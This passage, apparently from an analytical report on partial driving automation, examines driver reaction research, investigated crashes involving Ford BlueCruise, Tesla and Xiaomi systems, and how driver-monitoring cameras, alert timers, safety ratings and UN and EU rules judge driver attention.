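| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
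| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 metres in one second, more than the 9 metres it needs for a full emergency stop on a dry road. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation would not respond to any hazard, and there was a real or potential hazard about once a minute, so neither trust in the automation nor the rarity of hazards easily explains the delay.

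Lee and colleagues point instead to the link between eyes and hands. People who steer keep shifting their gaze between the near and far road because they need the information to steer, and automation breaks this link. A simpler reason may be that a supervisor's hands and feet start further from the controls. The measure may also slightly favour manual driving, because it counted any steering movement over 2 degrees, which could include some ordinary steering.

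Looking away from the road has a similar effect. The NTSB cites a simulator study of manual driving by Horrey and Wickens (2007), in which hazards appeared only after drivers had looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances into the car of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond and collided more often. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

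By contrast, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, found that the time people had spent looking away did not change how often or how quickly they detected imminent hazards. But their participants only had to press a hand-held button. Both results could be right if people notice a hazard quickly and the delay comes in deciding what to do and moving the car, as it seemed to in Leeds.

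The evidence is mixed on whether keeping hands on the wheel helps. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with hands-on automation than with hands-free. On the Swedish track, Pipkorn and colleagues found that a hands-on requirement made no difference to drivers' responses. Active steering may matter more than contact with the wheel. Based on an owner survey, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* favours systems, such as BlueCruise, that stay on while the driver steers within the lane.

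### Evidence that drivers cope

On the Swedish track, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object after half an hour of almost faultless automation, even though the car gave no warning. Lee and colleagues also report that earlier simulator studies found no major overall difference in hazard perception between manual driving and Level 2 automation.

Supporters of partial automation argue that it gives drivers less to do and so leaves them more attention for the road. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes one version of this argument, in which a car that keeps its lane and following distance may reduce the risk when congestion or poor visibility puts a driver under heavy load.

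Evidence from Leeds gives this some support. Drivers noticed one potential hazard, a pedestrian who approached from the left and stopped at the kerb, about half a second earlier with automation than without it. They did not notice the other five kinds of event any earlier with automation, and they were less likely to brake or steer for pedestrians who might have stepped out.

The argument is most convincing for short spells in dense traffic, where drivers have plenty to watch and driving by hand is tiring. It is weaker on an empty motorway at night, where driving already takes little work, and in fog or glare, where the car's sensors may perform worst.

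### When a more reliable system is no safer

Bainbridge's irony can be written as a simple product:

harm = rate of dangerous failures × chance that the driver misses them

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that every missed failure causes a crash.

| System and driver | Dangerous failures per million miles | Share missed | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 2% | 2 |
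| Ten times more reliable, driver equally attentive | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Ten times more reliable, misses triple | 10 | 6% | 0.6 |
| Ten times more reliable, misses rise tenfold | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Ten times more reliable, misses rise twentyfold | 10 | 40% | 4 |

Making a system more reliable does not reduce crashes if the share of failures the driver misses rises by the same factor as the failure rate falls. But that share cannot exceed 100%, so a driver who starts by missing 2% of failures can become at most fifty times worse. A system that fails a hundred times less often would therefore at least halve the number of crashes, even if the driver slept. The danger is greatest at intermediate reliability, when the system works well enough that drivers stop paying attention but still fails often enough that they need to.

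The best evidence on how steeply misses rise as hazards become rarer comes from the dashboard clips. When hazards fell from 10% to 1% of clips, the share that people missed rose by a factor of only 1.6. In 1,000 clips, they would have missed about 37 of 100 hazards in the first case and 6 of 10 in the second, so rarity alone raised the miss rate far too little to cancel the benefit of having fewer hazards.

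However, the clips were so short that people missed many hazards even when hazards were common, which left little room for a tenfold rise in the miss rate. An attentive driver with several seconds to look misses far fewer. Kosovicheva and colleagues' participants became less willing to report a hazard when hazard frequency fell from 50% to 4%. If they had missed only 1% of common hazards, the same drop in willingness would have raised the miss rate to about 5%. The miss rate would have risen fivefold while hazards became 12.5 times rarer, so the total number missed would still have fallen.

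Rarity is only one of the mechanisms, and those experiments did not involve automation. Suppose rarity doubled a driver's misses, distraction after a month of use tripled them, and fatigue late in a drive doubled them again. If the effects multiplied, misses would rise twelvefold, enough to outweigh a tenfold improvement in the system. But the effects probably overlap. Drivers in the IIHS studies did become more distracted, but no one measured how many more hazards they missed.

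A partial cancellation therefore seems likely, and a complete one is possible but unproven. No road study appears to have compared how often drivers miss the failures of two systems that differ only in reliability. Such a study would have to count both the failures drivers caught and the ones they missed. Crash investigations don't provide that count because they start from the missed failures.

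## What do the investigated crashes show?

Crash investigations can establish what the car and the driver each did in the last few seconds before impact. The two Ford crashes of 2024 are the best documented, because the NTSB recovered data from both cars. Four other crashes, three involving Teslas and one a Xiaomi, involved other kinds of failure, although some of the evidence comes from the carmakers.

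In each crash, what the design allowed is a separate question from what the car and driver did. The design can make a crash more likely even when the car works exactly as its maker intended and the driver is plainly at fault.

### San Antonio: a stopped car on a straight road

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The Ford hit it from behind at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The Honda rolled onto its roof and its driver died.

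The road was straight, dry and lit. According to the NTSB, a driver could see the Honda's position from 1,300 feet (396 metres) away, a distance the Ford would cover in about 12 seconds. The Honda's hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived, and a laboratory examination of one bulb showed that the car's brake or parking light was on at impact. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

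A Chevrolet driver reached the Honda before the Ford did and changed lanes, faster than usual but without jerking the wheel. She estimated that she saw the collision in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later. The NTSB concluded from this gap that the crash was not a cut-out, so the Ford driver had an open view.

The car held its speed and its lane. Its emergency braking was switched on but received no request to brake, and its cruise control was not designed to slow for a stationary vehicle when the car was travelling above 65 mph. Nobody knows whether the camera or the radar detected the Honda. The module that should have recorded this saved no data about the crash, possibly because the impact cut its power.

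The driver was following directions to a charging station and spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the navigation screen. He did not brake or steer. It is not known why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit for driving in Texas.

### How late could an attentive driver have acted?

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts, the distance it covers while the driver reacts and the distance it covers while braking:

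stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The Ford was traveling at 33.4 m/s. The NTSB assumes that a similar car can typically brake at 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², on a dry, level road. The table uses reaction times of 1.5 and 2 seconds, the averages that Horrey and Wickens measured after short and long glances away from the road.

| | Reaction time 1.5 s | Reaction time 2 s |
|---|---|---|
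| Distance covered while reacting | 50 m | 67 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 57 m | 57 m |
| Total stopping distance | 107 m | 124 m |
| Latest moment to notice the hazard | 3.2 s before impact | 3.7 s before impact |
| Time in view before that moment | 8.7 s | 8.2 s |

A driver who looked up at any time in the first eight seconds could have stopped. Eight seconds before impact, when the Honda was still 267 metres away, the car sounded an alert telling the driver to watch the road. If he had looked up then and kept looking, he would have had almost five seconds to recognise the danger before it was too late to stop.

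Eight seconds is an overestimate, however, because a driver can see a car long before it becomes clear that the car is not moving. According to the NTSB, the main clue at night would have been looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer. This growth is slow at first, and the Honda's apparent width took almost six seconds to double as the distance fell from 396 to 198 metres. A driver who recognised the danger only at that point would still have had 2.7 seconds to spare, which is enough for someone who is watching the road.

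A driver who waited to see whether the car would brake by itself would have had only about 1.6 seconds left to decide.

Braking slightly too late to avoid the crash would still have helped. If the driver had started full braking half a second after the last moment when it could have prevented the crash, the Ford would have hit the Honda at about 40 mph, where serious injury is much less likely. If the driver had started one second after that moment, the impact would have been at about 57 mph.

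### Philadelphia: too fast through a work zone

Eight days later, at 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E was also travelling in hands-free mode in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra both died. One was standing beside the Elantra and the other was getting out of it.

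The crash happened in a work zone with a speed limit of 45 mph. The lanes were narrower than usual but still wide enough for the hands-free mode to stay on. The road curved and passed over a slight crest, so the Elantra came into view only about 524 feet (160 metres) ahead.

Speed therefore mattered much more than it did in San Antonio. The table shows how much time an attentive driver would have had to recognise the hazard, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and full braking.

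| Speed | Time in view | Stopping distance | Time left to recognise the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph, the limit | 7.9 s | 51 m | 5.4 s |
| 65 mph | 5.5 s | 87 m | 2.5 s |
| 71 mph, the Ford's speed shortly before impact | 5.0 s | 99 m | 1.9 s |

Travelling at 71 mph instead of 45 mph cut the time available to recognize the stopped cars by almost two-thirds. The actual time may have been even shorter, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had just swerved around them. The Ford recorded only two seconds of data on what was ahead, too little for the NTSB to determine when the Genesis had moved aside or whether it had blocked the view of the Elantra.

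Two seconds before impact, the Elantra was 64 metres away, but the software was tracking a different car as its lead vehicle. That car was moving, slightly further away and 4.7 metres to the right. The NTSB says it was probably the Genesis, which was already in the next lane. The software then lost track of that car and recorded no vehicle ahead for about a second, until it registered the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact.

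By then, even immediate full braking would have cut the impact speed only to about 62 mph. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds but doesn't record whether the warning sounded.

The driver was 23 years old. The NTSB estimates from a hospital blood test that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis. An image from the car's camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph.

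The system's design allowed the car to travel 27 mph above the 45 mph limit. Ford's optional speed-limit function was almost certainly off, because it permits at most 20 mph above the limit. Switching it on would have helped only modestly, since the car could still have travelled at 65 mph at the highest tolerance. If the camera had missed the 45 mph signs, the car would have relied on its map, which still gave the usual limit of 55 mph, and could have travelled at 75 mph.

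### How the NTSB divided the causes

The NTSB names a probable cause and then contributing factors, without assigning percentages to them. In both crashes, it listed the driver's failure to respond first and attributed that failure partly to overreliance on the automation, but the contributing factors differed.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | Distraction, probably by the navigation system | Alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone |
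| Contributing: the car | Inability to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle | Poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise, which permitted excessive speed |
| Contributing: other | The Honda's position in the lane, possibly due to its driver's impairment | Driving about 27 mph over the limit |

The NTSB counted the missed detection as a contributing factor only in the San Antonio crash, even though the Philadelphia car also failed to brake. In the Philadelphia case, it criticised Ford's choice about capping speed, which Ford could have made differently with the radar it already had.

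The NTSB asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to tighten the speed tolerance. Keeping the braking on would not have changed the San Antonio or Philadelphia crash, because neither driver had switched it off. The speed recommendation applies more directly to Philadelphia. A tolerance tied to the posted limit would have made little difference in San Antonio, where the car was only about 5 mph over.

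A Ford spokesperson told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to the television station KTVZ. Shepardson of Reuters reported that Ford also said one of the crashes involved alcohol and promised to seriously consider the recommendations.

Ford's statement about defects is consistent with the NTSB's findings, which describe no broken part in either car. But it doesn't address the NTSB's criticism of what a working system could not detect and what it let drivers do. In the news release on the two crashes, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy called for stronger safety standards and better oversight (NTSB, 2026). Reuters reported that NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise pending at the time.

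Prosecutors considered only the driver's role in the Philadelphia crash. They charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date as of March 2026, according to Newsday.

### Barriers in California and China

In both Ford crashes, the car failed by continuing to drive as before. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered itself into a barrier. The NTSB found that the driver had been playing a game on his phone, and it treats the crash as a clear example of deliberate misuse. It attributed his inattention to overreliance, as it did in its other investigations of partial automation.

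The Xiaomi crash of 29 March 2025 differs because the car detected the obstacle. An SU7, an electric saloon, was driving at 116 km/h (72 mph) at night on a motorway in Anhui province, China, with Xiaomi's highway assistance on. Road works had diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway, between barriers. The car hit a concrete barrier, and all three people on board died.

Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, gives the log that Xiaomi published:

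| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Assistance on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Request to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | "Obstacle ahead" warning, and the car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes control, steers left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Driver steers slightly right, with the brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Impact, at an estimated 97 km/h (60 mph) |

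According to this log, the driver responded quickly, within about a second or two. But at 116 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes fully needs 101 metres to stop, a distance the car would cover in 3.1 seconds without braking. The log shows roughly two to four seconds between the warning and the impact, and TechNode (2025) reports no more than three, so a normal response might not have prevented the crash. TechNode also cites Chinese guidelines that suggest at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver's return to control. At this speed, a car travels 322 metres in that time.

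The driver used less than half of the brake pedal's travel, and harder braking would have lowered the impact speed. She may have been trying to steer around the barrier instead, or she may still have been working out what the warning meant, since it came at the same time as the problem.

The automatic emergency brake did not help. Xiaomi said that it brakes for other vehicles at speeds of up to 135 km/h but not for cones, barriers or guardrails, because responding to these could cause false braking. Ford restricted its cruise control because of the same trade-off, but in the SU7 it meant that the car had no automatic emergency braking for the objects that mark out road works. The version of the SU7 that crashed also had no lidar.

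TechNode noted that the driver could be liable because Chinese rules treat such systems as Level 2 at most. It also noted that Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, had promised the company would take responsibility. The log is Xiaomi's own preliminary account, and the car's owner, whose fiancée died in the crash, was sceptical of it.

In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars for a software update. According to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*, the regulator found defects in how the highway function recognises, warns of and handles certain extreme situations. Insurance Journal's *China’s EV Automaker Xiaomi to Fix Assisted Driving Issue* (2025) also mentions insufficient early warnings. The recall concerns the function that was on in Anhui, but it does not establish what caused the crash there.

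### Key Largo: a jury's percentages

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged ran a stop sign and a flashing red light in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. Its driver had dropped his phone and was bending down to find it. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside it and severely injured her boyfriend.

Autopilot has two functions, cruise control and lane centring, and neither stops the car at a junction. So when a driver looked away for three seconds, the car travelled 83 metres with nobody watching for the stop sign.

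In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* sets out the damages:

- **Compensation.** The jury put the losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million.
- **Punishment.** The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million.

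The driver thus bore most of the responsibility, but most of the money Tesla has to pay is a penalty for its own conduct. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" alone showed Tesla was willing to mislead people. Tesla's lawyers replied that the plaintiffs had concocted a story blaming the car, although the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*.

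Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reports that the trial judge also sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's net compensatory damages. That cap would be about $129 million if the court counts only Tesla's share.

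The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, also filed a brief and listed the case as pending. It objects to what it calls a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". For other carmakers, the main legal dispute is whether such a duty exists. If the verdict stands, following common industry practice may not protect a maker whose drivers predictably misuse a system. If the appeals court accepts the Chamber's argument, pressure to add safeguards will have to come mainly from regulators and buyers.

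### Katy: full acceleration on a residential street

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was driving along a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit in Katy, Texas, with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on. The street ended at a junction, but the car went straight on, crossed a driveway and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Fortune, 2026). Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way, reached 73 mph and kept the pedal down even after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

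The recovered data support Tesla's account. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver engaged the system, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

The two statements don't contradict each other, because the accelerator can override a car's speed control without switching the automation off.

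The data also don't show why the driver pressed the accelerator, because a driver who mistook it for the brake could leave the same record as one who meant to speed up. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and NHTSA has opened its own investigation.

The car allowed full acceleration on a 30 mph street that was about to end. Drivers sometimes need to overrule the software quickly, so a car that refused could also be dangerous. But the software was following a route with a turn ahead, and it could have used that information to flag the command as a possible mistake. Even if the software did not cause the crash, there is still a design question about whether Tesla should have built in such a check.

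### What the cases share and where they differ

The table separates the three parts of each crash. The last column lists design features that allowed the crash, not findings of legal fault.

| Crash | What the machine did | What the driver did | What the design allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | Held its speed | Looked mostly at the navigation screen | Hands-free driving at speeds where the car may miss a stopped vehicle |
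| Philadelphia | Registered the stopped car too late | Drove impaired, probably using a phone | Hands-free driving 27 mph over a work-zone limit |
| Mountain View | Steered into a barrier | Played a phone game | Continued automation without an attentive driver |
| Anhui | Warned and began to slow | Took over quickly but braked only partly | High speed into road works, without emergency braking for barriers |
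| Key Largo | Drove through a junction | Reached for a phone | Automation on a road with a stop sign it would not obey |
| Katy | Accelerated on command | Pressed the accelerator fully | Full acceleration on a residential street |

In San Antonio, Philadelphia, Mountain View and Key Largo, the drivers failed at the first step of supervision, noticing the hazard. If the car had made them look up in time, it might have prevented the crash, though this is less certain in Philadelphia, where the driver was also drunk. In Anhui, the driver noticed the hazard and acted but had too little time, so she needed an earlier warning or a slower approach. In Katy, the driver's action created the danger, and a camera that checked only where he was looking might not have detected a problem.

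Although the crashes differed, Ford and Tesla both responded by emphasising what the driver did, and they were largely right about the facts. Investigators and the Miami jury also considered whether the carmaker should have expected that behaviour and designed for it. Drivers predictably speed, look at navigation screens and reach for their phones, so a design that is safe only when they do none of these things will sometimes fail.

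These six crashes are not a representative sample, partly because makers may not hear of a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, three of them fatal, but the NTSB thinks the national data are probably incomplete. It has asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to record what the system was doing and to notify the maker after a serious crash.

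## How does the car check that the driver is paying attention?

Driver monitoring systems in production cars infer attention from a sign that usually goes with it, either a hand on the steering wheel or a face and eyes turned towards the road. If that sign is absent for long enough, the car begins a series of alerts. But a driver can give the sign without paying attention, as both Ford drivers did in the last seconds before their crashes.

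### Hands on the wheel

The older method relies on a torque sensor in the steering. Cars with electric power steering already have one, so the method costs the maker little.

The sensor measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, so on a straight road, a driver who rests both hands on the wheel without turning it can produce the same reading as one who isn't touching it. Some makers instead use a touch-sensitive wheel, which detects the driver's hands. Neither kind of sensor detects where the driver is looking.

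In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida. According to the NTSB, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver applying torque to the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of that time. He may have held the wheel for longer, but the data can't show whether he did.

Drivers can also fool these sensors. Some cars register a weight on the wheel as a hand, as Mütze (2024) points out in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*. He is the automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group.

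### Face and eyes

The newer method uses a camera that points at the driver. In the 2022 Mach-E, the camera sits on top of the steering column. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. Only gaze in the windscreen zone counts as attentive, so even a careful look out of the side window counts as looking away.

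Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024) distinguishes two ways of looking away: "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the whole head, and "lizard" movements, in which the driver moves mainly the eyes. A system that tracks only the head will miss lizard movements. Eye tracking is also imprecise. The Mach-E's camera can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 6.6 centimetres at the bottom edge of the windscreen.

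Ford designed this camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature detects drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it is unavailable during automated driving, when sleepiness is more likely to emerge.

### From the first alert to the lockout

The Mach-E's timer starts when the driver looks away from the road. The NTSB describes the sequence that follows in a car running BlueCruise 1.0, the version in both crashed cars:

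- **After 5 seconds,** the car shows a message on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instrument panel, the message comes alone and the chime follows 3 seconds later.
- **If the driver still does not look up,** the alerts become more urgent, with a continuous sound and a signal that the driver can feel.
- **If that fails too,** the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

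The hands-required mode also checks for torque on the wheel and shows a first warning after 15 seconds without any.

If the driver doesn't respond, slowing the car down is safer than switching the system off, which would leave nobody steering. But the cars behind may fail to detect a car that is crawling or stopped in a motorway lane.

As a last step, some systems lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip. Under the test rules in IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), this lockout must start only after the driver has taken back control, and it must last until the driver restarts the car.

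### A timer that any glance could reset

Ford's timer counted only unbroken looks away from the road, so a 0.2-second look at the windscreen reset it to zero. The table shows the timer's count over the San Antonio driver's last five seconds, based on glance data that the NTSB recovered from the car.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Duration | Ford's timer at the end | Total time off the road |
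|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

The driver spent 80% of the time looking at the screen, but the timer never got a third of the way to an alert. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each glance at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum recommended in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices.

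In the worst case, a driver who alternated between looking away for 4.9 seconds and looking at the road for 0.2 seconds would spend 96% of the trip looking away and never receive an alert.

Euro NCAP's current protocol, as the NTSB summarises it, requires a car to alert a driver who looks away from the road for more than 3 seconds at a time. The car must also detect repeated glances away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a look at the road lasting 2 seconds resets the count.

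It is less clear that this would have saved the San Antonio driver. The four seconds in the table are not enough to reach the limit, so the result depends on what he did earlier. The car had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds.

If the driver never kept his eyes on the road for two full seconds between those alerts, the count would have reached 10 seconds by the second alert, when Ford's simpler timer sounded anyway. If he did, the count would have restarted and might have reached 10 seconds about 2.6 seconds before impact, or not at all. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react had to notice the stopped Honda at least 3.2 seconds before impact.

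The other parts of the protocol look more useful here. A 3-second limit would have brought the last alert forward by at least two seconds, to 10 seconds or more before impact. If the alert had continued until the driver had watched the road for two seconds, he would have had a proper look at the Honda from perhaps 200 metres away. That still might not have been long enough to realise that it wasn't moving.

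The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but most of the first long glance came before those 30 seconds began, so the recorded minimum is nearer 10. Either figure supports the NTSB's main point that a system that judges each glance separately cannot detect a driver who keeps looking back at a screen.

### A phone in the line of sight

The car alerted the Philadelphia driver 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, it recorded her as looking towards the windscreen, although she was probably using a phone.

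NTSB investigators later put a stand-in driver in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to hers and checked how the system classed his gaze. When he looked at a phone in his line of sight to the road, the system consistently classed him as looking through the windscreen. When he looked just below the windscreen, it nearly always correctly classed him as looking away. The camera measured the direction of his gaze reasonably well but could not detect what he was looking at.

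The test involved one person, who was three inches taller than the driver who crashed. The NTSB concludes that the system would have let the driver use a phone without an alert, but not that this certainly happened.

To solve this problem, the car has to detect the phone, or at least that the driver's hands are full. A better gaze tracker alone would not be enough. Euro NCAP now requires a system to detect phone use for a top rating.

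### What the safety ratings measure

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation. Of the 14 systems rated, none was good, one was acceptable (Teammate in the Lexus LS), two were marginal and 11 were poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

IIHS gives penalty points in seven categories, and a total of 50 or more means a poor rating. Three categories concern monitoring directly, and each can cost up to 30 points:

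- **Driver monitoring.** The car must detect when the driver's eyes are off the road, when the head is down and when the hands are off the wheel or holding something.
- **Attention reminders.** Two kinds of alert must begin within 10 seconds. A third kind, or slowing, must follow within 20.
- **Emergency procedures.** The car must begin to slow within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the automation.

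These limits are generous, since a car travelling at 70 mph covers more than a kilometre in 35 seconds. Even so, seven systems gave no double alert within the first 15 seconds. Only General Motors' system met every emergency requirement, and three systems took no emergency action when the driver ignored repeated warnings. Teammate responded much faster, giving a double alert after 4 seconds and starting to slow the car after 16.

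A car could monitor its driver perfectly and still get a poor rating, because the rating also includes other categories, such as whether the driver has to approve lane changes. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for systems that work when the driver has unfastened the seat belt or switched off emergency braking or lane departure prevention.

IIHS rated Ford's BlueCruise poor overall, but the system met every requirement for attention reminders. It came very close to meeting those for driver monitoring, falling short because it did not detect when the driver's hands were full. The NTSB describes IIHS's view of BlueCruise as favourable compared with its rivals, which fits those two categories but not the overall rating.

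BlueCruise could pass the reminder test despite its timer because the test driver looks down once and keeps looking down. The test doesn't include glances like the San Antonio driver's. IIHS also tests in daylight and good weather, while both Ford crashes happened at night.

The ratings describe the software of early 2024, and IIHS expected makers to improve it quickly. The two Tesla systems, both rated poor, ran software that predated Tesla's December 2023 recall. Ford has since updated BlueCruise from version 1.0 to 1.4, according to Dnistran.

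### The rules in Europe

European law goes further than American law, which sets no performance standard for driver monitoring. The main regulation is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers partial automation and came into force in September 2024. The EU and Japan apply UNECE's rules on assisted driving, but the United States does not.

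Mütze explains that the older rules required a car to check only for hands on the wheel. If the driver's hands were off, the car had to show a visual warning within 15 seconds and sound a warning after 30, and the system switched itself off after a minute. At 120 km/h (75 mph), a car covers two kilometres in that minute. Regulation 171 requires the car to stop if the driver does not respond.

The new regulation also introduced checks on where the driver is looking. Mütze described the draft shortly before the vote, but ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way for the roll out* confirms that the final version has the five-second limit. The table compares it with the other limits for a driver who looks away and does not look back.

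| Rule or system | First alert by | Distance covered at 70 mph | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, for top ratings | 3 s | 94 m | Separate limit for repeated glances |
| EU distraction warning, above 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 110 m | Up to 1.5 s longer allowed in exceptional cases |
| UN Regulation 171 | 5 s | 156 m | Stronger alert 3 s later (draft) |
| Ford BlueCruise 1.0 | 5 s | 156 m | Chime by 8 s, then stronger alerts and braking |
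| IIHS, for a good rating | 10 s | 313 m | Third kind of alert, or slowing, by 20 s |

The EU distraction warning is a separate requirement that has applied to all new cars since July 2026, including those without partial automation. It is stricter than Regulation 171 about how long a driver may look away but covers fewer directions, since a car has to detect only long looks towards the driver's lap or feet. Regulation 171 covers looks towards anything that isn't relevant to driving. Its drafters stopped counting the dashboard area as relevant at ETSC's suggestion, so a long look at a navigation screen should trigger an alert.

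Mütze argues that five seconds is far too long for a system that encourages distraction. He wants a two-second limit, citing a 2006 study of everyday driving in which longer glances at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A limit that short would produce many more alerts, some for drivers checking a junction or a blind spot. According to the recorded data, it would not have triggered an alert for any of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the screen.

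In 2026 the rules have been moving towards relying less on the driver's hands and more on the camera. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January a UNECE working party endorsed amendments that would let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways and let cars begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The working party sent the draft to UNECE's World Forum, which makes the final decision, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Norway welcomed the draft's better driver monitoring but worried that the new freedoms brought assisted driving too close to automated driving.

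A separate proposal from April, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars stop prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). The World Forum has also adopted a new regulation on distraction warnings by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). The regulation is based on the EU's requirement, so it may also fail to cover looks at the dashboard.

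### Do alerts keep drivers attentive?

Alerts do get a quick response. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice alerted the driver to put his hands on the wheel and detected them within two seconds each time. He must also have looked up after each of the two later alerts about his eyes, because the car would otherwise have issued stronger ones.

A driver's response to an alert may not last. After the alert 29 seconds before the crash, the driver looked away again, and had been doing so for at least five seconds when the next alert came. Within three seconds of that alert, he was looking at the screen again.

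The month-long trial with Tesla drivers supports the same conclusion. The drivers were looking away more, but a carmaker that counted only escalated warnings would have thought they were improving.

Neither record shows how these people would have driven without any alerts, and they might well have looked away for longer. A camera with a short limit should prevent the longest lapses, which are the most dangerous. It is much less likely to produce steady supervision, because drivers learn exactly what the monitor requires and many will do no more.

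Even a driver who watches the road all the time may not be supervising the car. Some drivers on the Swedish test track hit an object while looking at it, and some in the Leeds simulator saw hazards as early as usual but reacted later. An eye-tracking camera would probably not have alerted either group.

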